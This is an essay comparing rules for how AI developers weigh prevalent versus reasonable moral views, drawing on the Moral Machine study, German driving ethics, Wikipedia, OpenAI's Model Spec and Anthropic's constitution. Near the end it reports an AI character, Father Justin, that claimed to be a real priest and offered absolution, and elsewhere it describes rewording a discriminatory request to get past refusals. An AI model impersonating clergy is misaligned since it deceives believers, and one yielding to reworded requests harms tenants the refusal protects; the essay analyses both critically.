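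Three questions put to invented people can't show how often this would happen. But a global model's jury is also mixed, with members from places like Lagos and Stockholm rather than from different centuries, so a developer who weights views by prevalence still has to specify how.

### Counting sources instead of people

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have long used something close to a gate with weights. They are supposed to give each view due weight, meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Its prevalence among the public or among editors does not count. In 2003 co-founder Jimmy Wales offered three rough tests. Editors should find it easy to support a majority view from standard reference works, and easy to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held by an extremely small minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in a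 side article, even if an editor can prove it is true.

D does better under this rule than in an American survey, because philosophers such as Peter Singer have defended it at length and an editor can easily name them. A also does well, since churches and Islamic jurists have written about it for centuries, although recent academic work probably leans against it.

Wikipedia requires sources whose publishers have a reputation for checking facts. This works well for excluding claims that the Earth is flat, but fact-checking can't establish whether homosexuality is wrong. Which moral views meet the requirement therefore depends largely on who gets published. Educated people in rich countries are more likely to be published, and they are also overrepresented in the text that models learn from.

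Wikipedia's policy also covers only description. Its editors are supposed to attribute moral judgements to someone, even the judgement that genocide is evil, rather than state them in the encyclopedia's own voice. Users also ask a chatbot for sermons, menus and advice, so its developer needs a rule that covers those too.

Wikipedia rejects equal space partly to avoid false balance, where readers mistake a fringe opinion for half of a live debate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest instead stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models were bad at this. A model could then explain two views at equal length and add that 96% of Nigerians hold one of them. The user would learn which view is common without getting a worse explanation of the other.

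### A commission that overruled the public

Self-driving cars were an early case in which researchers could compare a popular moral preference with an official rule. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed website visitors a car that could not avoid killing someone and asked which of two groups it should spare. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and estimated how nine factors, including age, sex and the number of people in each group, affected those decisions.

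Players most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so players saved the young about three times in four when they had to choose between the two. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. The sample was self-selected, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, but players worldwide preferred to spare some kinds of people over others.

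The ninth rule of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had already strictly prohibited cars from choosing between victims by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition. The transport minister appointed the commission's 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. They argued that nobody may sacrifice an innocent person to save others, because this treats that person as a mere instrument, and they cited a 2006 constitutional court judgment to the same effect.

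The commission did allow for programming that reduces the number of people hurt, provided it lowers every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so everyone has reason to want such a car, just as everyone has reason to want a vaccination programme even though it harms a few people. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are in imminent danger, and they published that disagreement with their rules.

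Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why and handle the backlash when a car kills a child. They did not conclude that Germany should have followed the public. The review rule extends the need to explain to language models. A developer might decide that nobody may exclude a view held by a tenth of adults in any large country until a second team has heard from people who hold it and published the reasons for excluding it.

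That review could be short for C, because the reasons against helping a man hit his wife are easy to state. For A, the team would first have to specify what it was refusing to do, because refusing to call gay sex wrong needs much less justification than refusing to help a pastor with a talk. D would get no review in the United States, because too few people there hold the view to trigger one.

A moral view's popularity can prompt a review without affecting the outcome. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall says the public suggested some unethical actions, such as saving dogs before criminals. A commission should be able to hear the case for that choice and still reject it.

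### Majorities that depend on the question

A prevalence threshold spares a model from discussing every eccentric opinion, and a developer can apply it with one survey. But a large majority can become a tiny minority when the survey offers different answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put simplified versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas to Americans and Britons. When participants had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% chose to save the women. Other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did. A rule that admitted any view with majority support would therefore admit or exclude "save women first" depending on whether the survey offered equal treatment as an option.

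In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the third option, equality, was the only one that did not mention killing, and that this made it more attractive. Bigman and Gray had used a blunter version in a follow-up, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

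The reply also reports answers from 585,531 Moral Machine players who could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The preference for the young remained strong, but the preference for people of high status gave way to a preference for equal treatment. Some majority views evidently depend on the survey method, and a developer with only one survey can't tell which ones.

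People may also approve of one policy and want another for themselves. Scientific American describes earlier research in which nearly 2,000 people said that a car should give equal weight to passengers and pedestrians, but that they would rather buy one that put its passengers first. A developer would therefore build a different car depending on whether it counted people's moral opinions or their buying preferences.

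These experiments did not cover A to D, but small choices could also move those views across a threshold. B averages 20%, so a one-point change could determine whether it meets a 20% threshold. The figures for A and C depend on which answers the analyst counts as agreement. A developer who wants a threshold should test two wordings and two cut-offs, and should not automatically exclude a view if the results conflict.

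### Asking more at each level

All the rules discussed so far decide whether a view gets in, or how much room it gets. Rising requirements depend on what the model is about to do with the view. One possible version is this:

| Level | What the view or request must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Describing | People hold the view or have argued for it, and it bears on the question |
| Withholding a verdict | Informed people still disagree in good faith, and neither established facts nor basic rights settle the matter |
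| Assisting | The user is applying the view to her own life, or to people who freely accept it |
| Endorsing | The developer can defend the verdict in public, including to people who reject it |
| Acting on others | The people affected have agreed, or a fair rule binds them, and the action breaches no basic right |

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving noted that a modern constitutional state keeps absolute prohibitions for borderline cases, such as the torture of prisoners, and otherwise weighs interests against each other. A developer can likewise set fixed bans on a model acting against people, but exclude almost no views when the model only describes what people think.

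This arrangement also limits the damage when a developer misjudges a view. If the developer wrongly decided that A is unreasonable, a single gate would stop the model from explaining to users in Lagos what most of their neighbours believe. With rising requirements, it would still describe A and could still help the pastor with his talk, so the mistake would affect only the model's verdicts. If the developer instead wrongly accepted C as reasonable, the ban on breaching basic rights would still stop the model from helping a man hurt his wife.

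### The four cases under each rule

The next table applies all six rules to the four views. It uses 59% for A, 20% for B, 25% for C and the American maximum of 4% for D, with a threshold of 10%. It assumes a generous gate, which admits A, D and voluntary obedience under B, but excludes C and any demand to coerce others. For rules that weight views by prevalence, the table uses a = 1, and the model gives the verdict of the larger side.

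| Rule | Describing | Withholding a verdict | Assisting | Endorsing | Acting on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | A 59%, B 20%, C 25%, D 4% of the answer | None | All, with effort in proportion | A; rejects B, C and D | Whatever most people want |
| Threshold | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | None | No limit for A, B or C |
| Gate with equal voice | A, B, D get half the answer each; C left out | A, B, D | A, B, D | None; rejects C | None |
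| Gate with weights | A 59%, B 20%, D 4%; C left out | None | A, B, D, with effort in proportion | A; rejects B, C and D | None |
| Review | A, B, C; D optional | A, B; D optional | A, B; D optional | None; rejects C | None, with published reasons |
| Rising requirements | All | A, B, D | A, B, D | None by default; rejects C | None |

Some of these results would be absurd in practice. A model can't put 4% of its effort into a vegan menu, so for assistance, "effort in proportion" can only mean how much work the developer puts into testing such requests. The threshold rule leaves the verdict on C open because both sides of that question are large, but it does not stop a model from acting on C. The proportional rule makes the model endorse A worldwide because of one uncertain survey figure for China. Without that figure, opinion is about evenly split.

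A gate with equal voice gives almost the same row as rising requirements because both use the same tests. The difference is that the gate also removes C from descriptions. A social worker in Lagos who asked why some women accept beatings would not be told what they believe, which she needs to know to help them.

The levels also separate requests that sound alike. If the requirements rise with each level, a model can write wedding vows for a woman who wants to promise obedience, but it can't help her husband read her messages to check that she obeys. It can plan a vegan's meals and draft her leaflet against slaughter, but if she manages an office, it can't secretly remove the meat from her colleagues' lunch orders.

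The best choice is probably to combine rising requirements with the review rule. The requirements prevent a view's popularity from justifying harm to other people, and the review makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a common view because its staff find it strange. When describing the views, the AI can explain each one equally and state as fact how many people hold it.

### Two replies to the user in Lagos

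Under proportion with Nigerian figures, a model that received the opening query about same-sex relations might write:

> Most Nigerians believe same-sex relations are wrong. Christians often cite the letters of Paul, and Muslims the story of Lot, and both teach that God made sex for husband and wife. Many parents add that marriage joins two families and gives them grandchildren. Pastors and imams often advise people who feel same-sex attraction to pray, resist it and seek a marriage partner. Elders may also describe these relations as a break with custom. A few Nigerians disagree that such relations are wrong.

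Three of the reply's 75 words (4%) describe dissent, matching the 4% of Nigerian adults who did not call homosexuality wrong. The reply never endorses A, and it may be accurate about local opinion. But it doesn't explain why anyone disagrees, and if the user is gay, its only advice to him is to pray and find a wife.

Under rising requirements, the model might write:

> Thoughtful people disagree about this. Most Nigerians, and many Christians and Muslims elsewhere, believe that sex belongs only between husband and wife. Others, including some religious people, think that a loving relationship between two consenting adults wrongs nobody, whatever their sex. Doctors don't regard homosexuality as an illness. I'd rather not tell you which moral view to take, but I can explain the arguments on either side. If you're asking because of something in your own life, I'll try to help with that.

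The reply gives the two sides similar space, and the user still learns which one is more common around him. The medical point does not depend on any moral view. The reply may satisfy neither a pastor nor a gay man. The rule would let a developer give a verdict instead, if it were willing to defend that verdict to both men as its own moral view.

### Signs that a rule is failing

Any rule that weights views by prevalence can create permanent minorities. In a healthy democracy, a citizen loses some votes and wins others. Suppose a developer sets ten defaults by majority, and 30% of users oppose each one. If users' opinions on the ten topics were unrelated, only about six users in a million would lose all ten times (0.3¹⁰). If 5% of users lose all ten times, chance can't explain it, and the developer should check whether those users would do better under equal voice, and whether any of the ten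 defaults burdens them in a way the developer couldn't justify to each of them.

A gate fails when nobody outside can contest it. Wikipedia's editors argue about theirs in public, where anyone can read each change and the reasons given for it. In September 2022, according to the talk page archive *Neutral point of view/Archive 61*, one editor added the words "in reliable sources" to a passage on weighing views, arguing that unreliable sources have zero weight. Another editor removed them, replying that a view's prominence doesn't depend on whether some editors call it reliable. The German commission also wanted public guidance on how to program the cars, and review by an independent expert body.

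A developer's gate is suspect if believers can't find out why it excluded their view, or if no complaint has ever changed a decision. The review rule can fail in much the same way while looking more open. If every review confirms the original exclusion, often in the same few sentences, the team is probably justifying a decision it had already made. It is also a bad sign if the team excludes rare views without explanation because only common ones trigger a review.

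Counts and verdicts also go out of date. Freedman imagines that researchers had succeeded in building AI in 1956 and aligned it to their own values, which people today would find repressive. The proposed remedy is to keep replacing jurors so that the jury contains only people recruited in the last few periods. If the jury covers ω periods and opinion moves by at most δ in each, the jury's average opinion can lag behind current opinion by up to (ω − 1)δ/2. American acceptance of same-sex relations rose about 1.5 points a year between 2001 and 2022, so a ten-year average would have been almost 7 points out of date. A shorter window is more current but includes fewer people, so its results are noisier. A developer should also set a date for reconsidering its gate.

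The easiest way to get around rising requirements is to reword a request. If the model won't help a landlord reject gay couples, he may ask instead for a scoring sheet that gives extra points to "traditional families", which presents an action against tenants as help with paperwork. If the model regularly refuses requests framed as action but grants the same requests framed as assistance, the developer is classifying them by their wording and should ask who would be harmed.

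## What developers' published rules do

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. Neither company states whether it accommodates a moral view because many people hold it or because it is reasonable. Each relies on prevalence in some passages and reasonableness in others, so how a model treats a common but unreasonable view, or a reasonable but rare one, depends on which passage covers the user's request.

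### OpenAI's rule on moral questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts its rules by who can change them. Nobody outside the company can change root or system rules. A business that builds on the model can override developer-level rules, and either the business or the user can explicitly override user-level rules. Guidelines are the weakest rules because even hints in the context can override them.

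That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI has revised it several times since, most heavily on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the new text with the old and finds the philosophy similar and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The document describes what OpenAI wants, and the company concedes that its current models don't fully follow it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

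Under a user-level rule in OpenAI's 2025 text, a model asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental human rights violations are an exception, and the model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. The exception applies regardless of how many people support the violation, so it works as a reasonableness test for when the model should give a verdict.

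OpenAI bases the space each view gets partly on prevalence. The model should make the strongest case it can for each position and divide its attention among them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, or what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict.

OpenAI's sentence doesn't say how to combine a view's acceptance with the evidence for it. Multiplying the two and averaging them are both fair readings, and the choice can matter a good deal. Suppose 60% of people believe that gay men endanger children and 40% reject this, while the evidence scores 0.1 for the claim and 0.9 against it. If a developer divides attention in proportion to the results, the claim gets 14% of it under multiplication and 35% under averaging.

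Evidence can't do much to determine A's share of attention, because no measurement would show that same-sex relations are wrong. If both sides score equally on evidence and the developer multiplies that score by acceptance, A's share depends only on acceptance, and therefore on whose opinions she counts. A model that counted only Nigerians and gave dissenters one short sentence would follow the instruction on attention but break the one about making each side's strongest case. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), Mowshowitz had already objected that the first draft let popular opinion determine both attention and truth.

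C probably falls under the exception for rights violations. OpenAI doesn't define "fundamental", and its examples are much graver than C, but UN bodies have treated violence against wives as a human rights matter since the early 1990s. If C fell outside the exception, OpenAI's rules would treat it like any other moral question, and the answer would have to give it respectful space because a quarter of humanity accepts it in some form.

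The model could stay neutral on B or condemn it. It seems to take no stance on whether a wife should obey her husband. But whether the law should make her obey is a question about equal rights in marriage, and OpenAI doesn't say whether violating those rights is fundamental enough to condemn. If only acceptance counts, the model treats D neutrally and gives it very little space, though D should get more because of the evidence that animals feel pain.

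### Questions about the user's own life

OpenAI's sample answers are less neutral than its rule. In one, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with his wife. The model should answer that it is perfectly okay as long as it feels consensual and both are comfortable. Many believers who hold A would disagree. In another, someone asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day and gets an enthusiastic yes. OpenAI says this answer respects personal choice.

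A man in Lagos who asks "Is it okay that I love my boyfriend?" should presumably get a yes too, while a man who asks whether same-sex relations are wrong gets an account of what people think. A wife who asks whether it is okay that she likes to let her husband decide could also expect a yes. This has some merit, since a person asking about his own life may be looking for support, and a list of his neighbours' objections would be cruel. But the test in the sample answer is consent, which is a liberal standard of sexual ethics, and most Nigerians would think the yes to the man in Lagos is false.

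The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on a law blog, called an earlier version of the document "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". Its examples included the ban on hateful content about protected groups, which is a root rule and covers both religion and sexual orientation. OpenAI wants the model to argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked, so a pastor can get a talk on chastity, but not one that demeans gay people. Likewise, a humanist can't get a speech that demeans Pentecostals.

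OpenAI also distinguishes criticizing a practice from criticizing a group. In another sample, the model calls conversion therapy for gay and transgender people outdated and harmful, and adds that this does not condemn any religion. When a user asks about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the model should explain why people value it and mention that some rulings conflict with human rights standards. An answer saying that modern courts should replace the jirga breaks the rules because it is judgmental. OpenAI asks for this respect specifically when a tradition is "less mainstream", so it can't depend on how many people follow the tradition.

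### Local opinion and local law

In its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, OpenAI promises that localisation will never override a rule above guideline level, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the group of principles containing this promise unchanged. In the 2025 text, the rule against taking a stance was a user-level rule, which is above guideline level. OpenAI therefore couldn't offer Nigerians a ChatGPT that condemns gay sex just because most Nigerians condemn it, but it could if Nigerian law required it. This exception applies whether or not the legislature was elected. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes of this kind, especially where they affect fundamental rights.

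OpenAI's rules protect fair description only weakly. The rule that no topic is off limits is just a guideline, so as written, localisation could remove it. Under another passage, refusing to engage with controversial topics counts as a way of steering users, which OpenAI forbids. The company would have trouble defending a Nigerian version that refused to discuss homosexuality when no law required it, but a critic would have to rely on the passage about steering rather than the guideline.

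Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have much more freedom, because OpenAI encourages them to keep the same promises but doesn't require it. In one sample, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. Under these rules, a church in Lagos could build a chatbot that teaches A.

A user's freedom ends where the model would act against other people. A user may ask for a flatmate advertisement that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people. Under a root rule on fairness, the model shouldn't discriminate by protected traits when it helps someone decide, "unless legally or contextually required". This rule covers a landlord who wants to reject applications from male couples. But the exception might help him in a country whose law penalises such couples, where tenants most need the rule's protection.

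The 2026 revision more directly addresses guessing what a user wants to hear. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and businesses can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they would like. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still report what both supporters and critics say. The user in Lagos should likewise get a balanced answer even if he has mentioned his church.

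The model may use what people have told it to help with practical tasks. It can compare job offers by priorities a user mentioned earlier, provided it states those assumptions and lets her correct them. It could also write a lesson plan to suit the school a Pentecostal teacher has described. This matches the distinction between guessing what a request means and choosing a verdict for the user.

Infobae reports that the revision also adds a principle about following relevant social norms. This could make the prevalence of a view matter again, depending on whose norms count as relevant when someone in Lagos asks a question. Norms about how to address an elder place little burden on anyone, but a norm against mentioning gay couples in front of children would burden gay children and the children of gay couples.

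One reason OpenAI gives for this deference has little to do with prevalence or reasonableness. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that models shouldn't judge instructions by the company's own idea of what is good for society, because it would then be settling moral questions for everyone. The argument is about authority, and it works well for assistance, where somebody has given an instruction, but it doesn't determine what the default should be when nobody has.

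### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on judgement than OpenAI's document does, and explains at length what kind of character Anthropic hopes Claude will have. It sets a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic justifies these limits partly on the grounds that some harms are so at odds with "widely accepted values" that hardly any benefit could outweigh them.

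Prevalence also matters in a second passage, where Anthropic wants Claude to keep to basic norms that most humans agree on, such as opposition to murder, torture and abuse, and to treat a conclusion that conflicts with them as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. In both passages, near-universal agreement keeps a model's reasoning from leading it to something terrible. There is no such agreement for or against A, so these passages neither support it nor count against it. Most of humanity opposes C, and "abuse" describes it fairly well.

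The passage on even-handedness has a different basis. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep divisions and doesn't usually volunteer opinions on contested issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people dislike it. The number of people on each side is not a criterion. Claude should probably withhold a verdict on A, because it looks similar enough to the ethics of abortion, unless Anthropic thinks informed people no longer disagree about A in good faith.

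Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold the view would recognise. Outsiders could test this by giving Pentecostals in Lagos Claude's account of A, mixed in with accounts that Pentecostals wrote, and asking which ones came from a believer. For assistance, the constitution has a useful honesty rule that explaining what a religious teaching means to those who believe it doesn't count as endorsing it.

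Anthropic's passage on pluralism comes close to contractualism. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic wants Claude to favour the strands that stress cooperation and fair terms for living together, and to act in ways that a wide range of people could accept. It also wants Claude to be wary of making the world more uniform, and adds that none of this means pleasing everyone. As with Rawls, the difficulty is that a man who thinks wives owe obedience may not accept those terms for living together as fair.

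Both documents lead to similar results on the sample requests, though sometimes for different reasons.

| Request | OpenAI (2025 text) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are same-sex relations wrong?" | Gives context, takes no stance | Gives a balanced account and may decline to share a view |
| "Write a talk on chastity for my youth group." | Helps, without demeaning gay people | Helps, and this isn't endorsement |
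| "Is a husband ever right to hit his wife?" | Says no, if this is a fundamental rights violation | Says no, in line with a broad consensus against abuse |
| "Reject the male couples." | Refuses under the fairness rule | Probably refuses, because it would treat the tenants unfairly |

Critics have called the constitution's tone WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and its comparison of Claude to a civil servant shows why. People expect officials to be reticent in countries where public office is supposed to be impartial. In many other places, people go to an elder or a priest for a verdict, and one who replied that informed people disagree would be failing at his job. Anthropic could answer that Claude doesn't have an elder's role, but a user in Lagos who wants guidance may still find its reticence foreign.

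The company's 2023 constitution dealt with culture more bluntly. It instructed the model to prefer answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience, and it took other principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a choice Varshney objected to. These principles could conflict on B, since the declaration gives spouses equal rights. The 2026 text instead lists many values for Claude to weigh, including equal treatment, the protection of vulnerable groups, human communities and traditions, and the welfare of non-human beings. D benefits from the last of these. For wives, equal treatment is less secure as a value to be weighed than as a right, because a strong enough tradition could in principle outweigh it. From a human rights point of view that is a real loss, even if Claude would almost always reach the same answer either way.

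### Asking the public

Both companies have also tried asking people directly. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults in 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

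Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and it found two. The researchers then favoured statements with support in both groups. The measure multiplies each group's rate of agreement:

C = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2)

Here A is the number of people in a group who agree with the statement and N is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. In an invented example, one group has 800 voters and the other has 200. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.19. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49, so it ranks higher.

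This method selects statements by prevalence but lets a large minority block them. The researchers dropped statements that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. They also dropped a suggestion that AI should be an ordained minister, because few people in either group liked it.

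The method would reject both A and its denial. With Nigerians as one group and Swedes as the other, A scores about 0.05 and its denial about 0.04, so only something like "explain both views respectfully" could pass. The veto doesn't protect small minorities, though. Gay people in Nigeria would be counted as part of a much larger group and have no score of their own, so the formula wouldn't block something that hurt them if both groups agreed on it.

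The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's version did as well on language and mathematics tests as the one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including disability and physical appearance. These results are encouraging for letting the public write rules, but every participant lived in the United States.

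OpenAI's exercise, which it reported in August 2025, was more international. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to value-laden prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared their preferences with the Model Spec's recommendations and turned the disagreements into proposals for its staff to accept, defer or reject. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the September 2025 version of the Model Spec included several improvements from this process, mostly clarifications.

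The proposals OpenAI didn't adopt show that it treated public support as a reason to reconsider a rule but kept the decision for itself. Many participants thought adults should be able to request erotica. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research to do this safely. It rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. This process resembles the review rule, but its weakness is that the people who wrote the original rule also decided whether to change it. A sample of 1,000 across 19 countries also averages only about 53 people per country, too few to show what Nigerians or Indonesians want.

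### Raters who disagree

A published rule reaches a model partly through people who rate its answers, and training has to handle their disagreements somehow. Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They collected 27,375 ratings of models' answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, on scales such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. They trained models on different groups' ratings and compared them.

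The groups rated the same answers differently. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 28% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently, so a company's choice of raters determines some of its model's values.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters also had a large effect. Suppose three of five raters find a sermon on marriage harmless and two find it toxic. Under majority voting, the model is trained only on the label "harmless." When Ali and colleagues kept the minority's ratings in the training data, toxicity fell by about 53% more than under majority voting. A five-point scale also worked about 22% better than a yes-or-no question.

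A fair developer doesn't always want lower toxicity. If the two objectors consider any statement of A toxic, training on their ratings may make the model avoid describing A at all. But if they are gay and the sermon calls them filthy, majority voting hides the objection the developer most needs to know about. The developer therefore has to look at what the minority objects to, and a company with raters in only two rich countries may never hear some of the objections.

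### Religious advisers and regional models

AI companies have begun to consult clergy. The acknowledgements for Anthropic's 2026 constitution list Catholic clergy among its outside readers. The Washington Post reported in April 2026 that the company had invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters to discuss Claude's moral behaviour. Shortly afterwards, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic and OpenAI met with leaders of several faiths in New York.

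These meetings show that the companies see religious users as people they need to understand, or at least to reassure. They are weak evidence of what believers want, because the companies chose whom to invite, and a priest in California may know little about what a market trader in Lagos expects from a chatbot. The clergy also had no vote. They contribute more through their arguments. A theologian can point out that a sentence misstates her church's teaching, and whether she is right doesn't depend on how many people she represents.

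Other organisations have built their own models. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and advertised its knowledge of Islamic culture and values. In the same month the Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched NurAI, which it described as aligned with Islamic law. Magisterium AI draws on a library of Catholic documents to answer questions. Singapore and Indonesia have supported models for South-East Asian languages, mainly to serve speakers whom American models serve badly.

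Governments and investors paid for most regional models, and governments also want control over data, a local industry and prestige. The existence of these models therefore does not prove that hundreds of millions of people want a model that shares their morality, though some surely do. The number of regular users would be better evidence, especially if those users could just as easily use ChatGPT. A regional model also may not have regional values, since Chinese models answer questions about same-sex marriage much like American ones do.

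A religious model can also get its own religion wrong. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains Catholic teaching, released an AI character called Father Justin. It claimed to be a real priest, offered a user absolution and told another that it would be acceptable to baptise a baby in Gatorade. Within days the organisation removed the character's collar and title and presented it as a layman. The organisation's complaint was about authority as well as accuracy, since Catholics believe that only an ordained priest can absolve anyone. A model may therefore serve believers better by quoting the teaching than by speaking as clergy.

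People who choose to use NurAI or Magisterium AI are asking for a religious perspective, and the developer can provide one without imposing it on anyone else. But a school or ministry that chooses such a model for its users can impose that perspective on them. For example, a gay pupil who has to use the model for homework hasn't asked for a religious view of his sexuality.
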